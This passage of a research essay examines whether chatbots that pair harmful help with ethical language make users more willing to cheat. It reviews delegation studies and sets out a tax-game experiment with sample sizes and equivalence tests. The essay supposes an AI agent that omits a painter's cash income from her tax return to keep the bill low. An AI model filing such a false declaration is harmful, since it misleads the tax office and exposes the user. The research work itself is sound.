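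Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which counts against the explanation that people who wanted to keep more money were simply more inclined to involve it. A control condition used the same procedure but replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program, which helped to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible agent from that of using any intermediary. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. However, keeping the money broke no rule, so the study is about selfishness rather than cheating.

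If people hand responsibility to a system that seems able to bear it, ethical framing might make this easier, because a chatbot that talks about fairness and its own values may look more like someone who can share the blame. A paired response could then do harm even if its arguments persuaded nobody. This is only a conjecture, because Tontrup and Sprigman do not report varying how much ethical language ChatGPT used.

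People also seem to think better of an AI's moral abilities when it suits them. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to donate either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven, and let them delegate the choice. In a study of more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 28% delegated when an AI would decide, compared with 18% when another participant would.

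When the alternative was an AI, participants rated AI's ability to make moral decisions higher if the donation might really be paid (2.81 out of 5) than if the choice was hypothetical (2.63). This difference did not appear when the alternative was a person. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raised their opinion of AI to justify passing it a real decision. The difference is small, about 0.17 standard deviations, but it is unlikely to reflect participants' prior opinions of AI because they were randomly assigned to real or hypothetical choices.

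Those who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. People who already feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate, so this does not show that delegating reduced their sense of responsibility. The participants who delegated also stood to gain no money from either donation. The painter has a stronger reason to overrate a chatbot's moral judgment, since doing so might save her money.

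Advice seems to shift responsibility less than delegation does. In the 2023 die-roll experiment, participants who knew the source of their advice rated who was responsible for their report, from 0 (entirely themselves) to 100 (entirely the adviser). The average was 28, with no significant difference between AI and human advisers. How justifiable participants found lying predicted the number they reported, but how much responsibility they gave the adviser did not. People who took advice to lie appear to have used it more to justify lying than to shift blame to the adviser.

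### Receiving instructions and doing it oneself

The painter could use AI to evade tax in two different ways. One is to tell an AI agent with access to her accounts to prepare her return and keep the bill low. If the agent left out her cash jobs, she would be in much the same position as the participants who set the dial towards profit. She would never have asked for a false figure, and she might not check the return closely enough to find one.

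She could instead ask a chatbot how to under-report her cash and then fill in the form herself. The delegation experiments do not fit this case well. Detailed instructions state the lie explicitly, which removes the vagueness that made cheating so common among participants who only set a goal. She must also enter the false number and sign her name to it. Her position is closer to that of a person who reads advice to lie and then reports a die roll than to that of a person who sets a dial. The estimated effect of such advice is 0.4 standard deviations.

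Even then, she could be vague with the chatbot about what she wants. If she asks what most people do about small cash jobs, and it replies that many leave them out and explains how, she can tell herself that she never asked how to cheat. That might make asking less embarrassing, but she would still have to fill in the form herself.

The difference between the two cases also affects whether the user reads the ethical framing. A painter who follows instructions will probably see at least some of the remarks around them. If an agent prepares the return, any remarks on honesty may sit in a log she never opens, and the false figure could reach the tax office before she has read either. Many people may prefer to do such tasks themselves, though. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather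 do it themselves in future.

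## How to test the effect in conversation

No published experiment appears to keep the harmful help in a reply fixed while varying the ethical framing around it, though some come close. Zheng and colleagues compared five kinds of reply, but the amount of help changed along with the wording, and participants judged the model instead of making a dubious choice themselves. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), 81 Americans watched videos of a robot responding to a person's request and rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to comply. These viewers had not made the request and gained nothing from the answer.

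*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* is the nearest match in structure. Every participant talked to a chatbot that had the same instructions to be approving, and only a banner above the chat differed. However, the banner warned about the chatbot's tendency to agree with people, not about the ethics of what the user had done.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would need to give participants a real chance to cheat and instructions for cheating that are useless outside the experiment.

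### A tax game with harmless instructions

In the game that Köbis and colleagues used, people earn money on a sorting task, and 35% of what they declare goes to the Red Cross. Economists have studied tax evasion with games like this for more than four decades, and behavior in them has matched real tax compliance fairly well.

The game also leaves room for cheating to rise or fall. Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues ran it with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to test promises to be honest (*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*). Young (2025) reports in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that a quarter of participants under-reported their income, and almost a third of those declared none.

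The usual form of the game is too easy for instructions to matter, since anyone can type a lower number. A small change would fix this. Participants could earn up to £1 in each of five rounds. The game's tax office would see the earnings from three rounds, which stand for customers who pay by bank transfer, but not from the other two, which stand for cash. Anyone who declared less than the visible income would pay a £2 fine. Participants would know that the office sees some rounds but not which ones.

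Someone who earns the full £5 and declares it all pays £1.75 in tax. Leaving out the two cash rounds cuts the tax to £1.05, which saves 70 pence at the charity's expense. Detailed help would identify the two cash rounds and explain how to fill in the form without triggering the fine. The painter could not use this information in real life.

### Writing the replies

The basic design crosses ethical framing with detailed help, so that half of the replies with ethical framing and half of those without it contain detailed help. Replies without help should explain something neutral, such as how the game calculates pay. They should not refuse, because a refusal would signal disapproval, which is itself a moral message.

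Warnings and excuses could cancel each other out in a single "ethical framing" group, so the experiment should separate them.

| Framing | What the participant might read |
|---|---|
| None | "The form has five boxes, one for each round you finished." |
| Warning | "Leaving out a round is a false declaration, and it takes money from the Red Cross." |
| Value talk | "Honesty and fairness matter a great deal to me." |
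| Justification | "A 35% tax is steep when the pay is this low." |

Testing each of these four with and without help makes eight groups. A ninth group could declare its income without any chat, which would answer Tappin's question about what people would have done without a chatbot.

The warning needs careful wording. Eleven of the 21 promises in Zickfeld and colleagues' experiment made no difference, and Young reports that these were mostly general statements such as "I am an honest person" or "Honesty fosters trust in society". The most effective promise mentioned reporting income from the sorting task. It reduced the share of tax lost to 11.6%, from 21% among people who made no promise. A vague warning might therefore fail even if a specific one would work. Even a specific warning might do less than a promise, because participants made the promise themselves but would only read the warning.

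The replies also have to match in everything except their moral content. Leib and colleagues used a good method in their die-roll experiment. They discarded advice of more than 100 words and gave a random selection of the rest to two coders who did not know the purpose of the study. They kept texts that both coders found coherent, clear and aimed in the intended direction, then drew 20 of each type. With 20 versions, the result does not depend on the wording of a single text.

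For the tax game, one more group could rate the replies for warmth, and another could use their instructions to fill in a practice form. If people make more mistakes after reading the version with the warning, the two versions are not equally useful, and a difference in cheating might only be due to confusion.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of true income that participants do not report. The game's software records what each person earned, so it can measure this share exactly.

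Participants should also rate how wrong it is to leave out a round. Licensing researchers have often neglected this measure. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) includes the reviews of Xiao and colleagues' plan to replicate Monin and Miller's hiring study. One reviewer, Ethan Meyers, pointed out that moral credentials are supposed to change how people interpret a dubious act, yet the original experiment didn't measure participants' interpretations. Meyers wanted the replication to measure them, using a scale with a label on every point and an option for people who felt they lacked the information to judge.

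The timing of this rating could bias the results. Asking people to rate the act before they declare might make them think about it and cheat less, but if they rate it afterwards, they might defend what they have just done. The simplest solution is to ask a random half of participants before and the rest after.

Three other outcomes help to explain why someone cheated:

- **Reasons.** Participants write why they declared the amount they did, and coders who cannot see the chat sort the answers.
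- **Blame.** Participants divide responsibility between themselves and the chatbot on the scale from 0 to 100 that Leib and colleagues used.
- **The next request.** After declaring, participants play five more rounds and can write to the chatbot again. Coders rate how openly the first new message asks for help with cheating.

A model could do some of the coding. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* used one to sort its chats, and a research assistant independently coded a tenth of them. The researchers dropped the five categories where the two agreed too little.

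Licensing would be easier to recognize if participants also rated their own honesty, because licensing is supposed to make people think better of themselves or feel that they have earned moral credit. An unrelated temptation would help too, such as paying participants according to what they report for a die roll that only they can see.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for replies with detailed help, always compared with plain help.

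| Explanation | Framing with most effect | Income hidden | Judged wrongness | Typical reason given | Blame on chatbot | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Value talk | More | Same | "I'm fair most of the time" | Same | More blatant |
| Approval | Justification | More | Lower | "It seemed fine" | Same | Seeks more approval |
| New reasons | Justification | More | Lower | Repeats the chatbot's reason | Same | Asks for similar excuses |
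| Shifted responsibility | Value talk | More | Same | "The chatbot told me how" | Higher | Asks the chatbot to pick the figure |
| Restraint | Warning | Less | Higher | "The charity would lose out" | Same | More honest, or none |

The entry for licensing is based on the assumption that the effect works through moral credits. Moral credentials should matter little in this game, because leaving out income is blatantly wrong.

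Four of the five explanations predict more cheating after a paired response, so that result alone would not be evidence of licensing. The die roll would help because "A 35% tax is steep" is no excuse for lying about a die. A participant who has only accepted that reason should report the die honestly, while one who feels she has moral credit could cheat on either task. Researchers could also randomize which task comes first. If cheating uses up a licence, value talk should have a larger effect on the first task.

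An experiment can separate the effect of approval from the effect of new reasons by using two versions of the justification. One gives a verdict with no reason ("Leaving those rounds out seems fair enough"), and the other gives a reason with no verdict, like the remark about the 35% rate. If the verdict alone increases cheating as much as the reason does, new reasons are probably not what causes the increase. Landes and colleagues' results suggest this could well happen.

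An earned licence requires the participant to do something, such as asking whether it is wrong to leave out a round. Researchers could test its effect by showing a random half of participants a button that sends this question. They would then compare everyone shown the button, including those who didn't press it, with everyone who wasn't shown it. Comparing people who ask with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in how much they care about honesty.

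The groups without help make it possible to test whether people treat a warning as a formality when instructions follow it. If they do, the warning should reduce cheating when it stands alone and do little when it comes with help. If it reduces cheating equally in both cases, the contradiction between the warning and the help does not seem to bother people.

### How many people the experiment needs

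With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true difference *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for *n* gives

people per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Testing whether a warning works differently with and without help means comparing two differences. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* describes such an interaction as a "difference of differences". It involves four averages instead of two, so its standard error is √(4/*n*), and a difference of size *δ* needs twice as many people per group:

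people per group ≈ 31.4 / *δ*².

| Comparison | Size of effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.31 (first licensing meta-analysis) | 163 |
| Two groups | 0.15 (top of the plausible range) | 698 |
| Two groups | 0.11 | about 1,300 |
| Difference between differences | 0.2 | 785 |
| Difference between differences | 0.15 | about 1,400 |

A researcher who believed the early estimate of 0.31 would recruit 163 people per group. If the true effect were 0.11, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in six. Tests of whether ethical language restrains users also need large samples. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that promises reduced cheating with an average effect size of 0.13, though in one of its studies the promise increased cheating. Detecting an effect of 0.13 takes about 930 people per group.

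Eight groups of 785 come to 6,280 people, which would be enough to detect a difference of 0.14 between any two groups. It would not be enough for three comparisons with plain help if researchers divide the 5% threshold by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. Detecting an effect of 0.15 would then require about 930 people per group.

These formulas suit ratings that spread out evenly, such as judged wrongness. Cheating is harder to study because most people declare everything. If 30% of participants cheat after plain help and 35% after a paired response, detecting the difference takes about 1,370 people per group, or roughly 11,000 for eight groups. That is expensive but possible, since Zickfeld and colleagues' 22 groups averaged almost 1,000 people each. A smaller first study, with about 4,100 people, could compare only plain help, warnings with help and justifications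 with help.

Taking a baseline measure before the conversation can greatly reduce the sample size needed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants in the two advice groups said before chatting how much they planned to donate. Judging by the published test statistic, this plan accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in their final donations. Adjusting for such a good predictor means a comparison needs less than a third as many people.

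However, people in the no-advice group were not asked for a plan, so they differed from the others in two ways: they did not chat, and they did not commit themselves in advance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* avoided this problem by asking everyone which way they were leaning before assigning them to a group.

Few people would admit in advance that they intend to cheat on a tax, so rather than ask about intentions, researchers could have everyone play the game once before the chat and use that first declaration as the baseline. But an honest first declaration is a good deed, and might itself license cheating in the second game.

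### Learning from a null result

If the experiment finds no significant difference, it may still have missed a real one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to show that any effect is too small to matter. Researchers choose limits in advance, such as −0.15 and +0.15. They then test whether the data rule out an effect of +0.15 or more, and whether they rule out an effect of −0.15 or less. If the data rule out both, researchers can conclude that the effect lies between the limits. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

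When the true effect is zero, a study needs about 17.1 / (limit)² people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within the limit. Lakens calculates 1,713 people per group for a limit of 0.1 and 429 for a limit of 0.2. A limit of 0.15 requires about 760, so an experiment with 785 people per group would be informative whichever way the result came out. A developer who only wants to check that ethical framing does not make cheating worse by 0.15 needs just one of the two tests, which requires about 550 people per group.

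Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used this method well. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. For some, a prominent label identified the chatbot as AI. The label changed the chatbot's persuasive effect by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval lies within the limits of 3.7 points (0.15 standard deviations) either way, which is good evidence that the label had almost no effect on persuasion.

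The experiment on warnings about flattery also set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest, but its results are less conclusive than its title suggests. Under its plan, a label would count as having no meaningful effect if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which leaves open whether those warnings made people slightly less sure of themselves. For willingness to repair the relationship, only the stronger warning met the rule for no meaningful effect.

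The choice of limit is partly a value judgment. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a better basis, because it can estimate how much extra cheating an effect of 0.1 would cause.

### Keeping live conversations comparable

Having participants talk with a model is closer to how people use chatbots than having them read a finished reply, but it is harder to control because the model adapts to each person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it directly. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving far less, about as much as the human advisers did. A model instructed to praise honesty might likewise say very different things to someone eager to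 cheat and someone nervous about cheating.

The solution is to let the conversation run freely at first and then script one reply. Participants could exchange two messages with the chatbot about the game. On the third turn, everyone would send the same question: "How can I keep more of my pay when I fill in the form?" The software would then randomly assign each person to a group and insert one of the prepared replies. Participants would declare their income before the chatbot wrote anything else.

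The groups do not exist before the third turn, so nothing earlier in the conversation can depend on them. As a similar precaution, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot no information about which label a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments. Disabling copying and pasting, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), is also useful because it keeps text from another AI out of the conversation.

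Some people will leave after the prepared reply, and the analysis must include them. Suppose 1,000 people get plain help and 1,000 get the same help with a warning, and 300 in each group will cheat whatever they read. After plain help, everyone stays and 30% cheat. The warning annoys 200 of the honest people, who quit. If the researchers analyze only the 800 who remain in that group, the 300 who cheat make up 37.5%. The warning appears to have increased cheating by 7.5 percentage points, although it only made honest people quit.

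The same problem arises whenever researchers select participants by something they did after the random assignment. Marek Vranka and Štěpán Bahník raised it when they reviewed the replication plan. The plan was to leave out participants who preferred a Black or female candidate for the second job. Vranka noted that people who worry about their reputation might choose such a candidate when they have no credential to protect them. Leaving them out would remove worried people from only the group without a credential. Excluding participants who cannot remember the chatbot's advice, as Krügel and colleagues did, carries a similar risk.

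Selecting participants by what they did before the assignment does not bias the comparison. Researchers can separately analyze those who asked about hiding income in the first two turns, since the prepared reply cannot have influenced that request. This group matters most because, like the painter, they asked for help on their own initiative. Attention checks should also come before the assignment.

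Each group's result should therefore include everyone the software assigned to that group. People who stop chatting can still fill in the declaration. For those who close the browser, researchers can calculate the result twice, first assuming that the missing people in one group all cheated and those in the other did not, and then assuming the reverse. If 3% of each group are missing, the two results will differ by six percentage points, which is more than the effect the study is designed to detect. Paying people only when they submit a declaration should help keep the number of missing people small.

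A fixed reply makes the experiment less realistic, because participants cannot argue with it or change the topic as real users do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention a similar limitation in their study, which required participants to chat for at least two rounds and so could not show whether a label would make people ignore the chatbot altogether. Once the fixed reply has produced a clear result, a second experiment could let the conversation continue and test whether the effect grows or fades.

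### Observation

Licensing may occur only when someone is watching, so the experiment should vary whether participants are observed. A researcher could greet a randomly chosen half of the participants on a video call and tell them she will read both the conversation and the declaration. The other half would learn that nobody will connect their answers with their names.

Testing all eight groups both with and without an observer would double the number of participants, so it makes sense to test only plain help and value talk with help. If value talk has an effect of 0.5 in front of an observer and none in private, roughly the gap in the corrected averages from past experiments, 126 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect the difference. If the gap is only 0.2, each group would need 785 people.

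Some participants will not believe what the researchers tell them about their adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants were truthfully told whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it. The study should ask participants who they thought they were talking to, but keep everyone in the main analysis regardless of their answer.

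A low rate of cheating would also make the result harder to interpret. Suppose 30% of people cheat in private and 5% cheat when someone is watching. An underlying effect of 0.15 would raise the first figure to about 35% and the second to about 7%. The framing would seem to matter more in private, even though its underlying effect was the same in both settings. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* relays a rule for such cases that an interaction smaller than both factors' separate effects may only be an artifact of the measurement scale.

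### Guessing the purpose, consent and debriefing

A chatbot that praises honesty and then explains how to cheat may make participants suspicious. If they guess that the study is about cheating, they may behave better than usual or try to give the researchers what they want. Each person should therefore see only one reply, and the first part of the chat should cover other aspects of the game.

At the end, researchers can ask participants, as an open question, what they thought the study was about. This is better than the indirect check by Teng and colleagues. People in their study found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers concluded from this that people had not noticed the persuasion. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

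Researchers can run the game without lying to participants. They can explain in the consent form that participants will chat with an AI system and that it may use replies prepared in advance. The form should not mention that some replies encourage cheating, because knowing this would probably weaken the effect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's persuasive instructions, its influence fell by about half, from 13.1 points to 6.3.

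Withholding this information makes the debriefing more important. Cheng and colleagues told participants afterward that the researchers had chosen the chatbot's stance and that it was not a real judgment of them. A participant who has read an excuse for tax evasion should be told the same, along with the argument against the excuse. The excuses should be about the game's tax rather than taxation in general, in case they still influence her after the study.

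Participants should keep what they earned, including anything they gained by cheating, and the researchers can make up the charity's loss. Nobody should have to answer questions about their real tax returns, because the answers could expose them to legal trouble.

### Simulated users and chat logs

Using language models in place of human participants would not answer the question, though it could save money. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated behavior depends on the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength, which researchers need to measure accurately to distinguish an effect of 0.15 from none.

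Simulations also need to be validated. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many attempts, which typically compare simulated answers with human data. One of them simulated 70 preregistered survey experiments. For paired responses, there are no human results to compare with. A simulated painter also can't gain money from cheating and may not feel guilty about it.

Simulated participants are more useful for testing the questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning to check whether they understand a question the same way. This could reveal, for example, that some readers think "How wrong is it to leave out a round?" is about breaking the rules of a game rather than dishonesty.

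Researchers can use logs of real conversations to see how models combine help with ethical language and what users ask next, which would help them write realistic replies. The logs rarely show what anyone did afterward. Researchers also cannot tell from them what a user who received a warning would have done after plain help, because models tend to add warnings to the more obviously harmful requests, and the people who make those requests may be more determined to begin with.

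Researchers can misjudge a chatbot's influence even with a complete log of the conversation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet it made people's choices more alike. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart.
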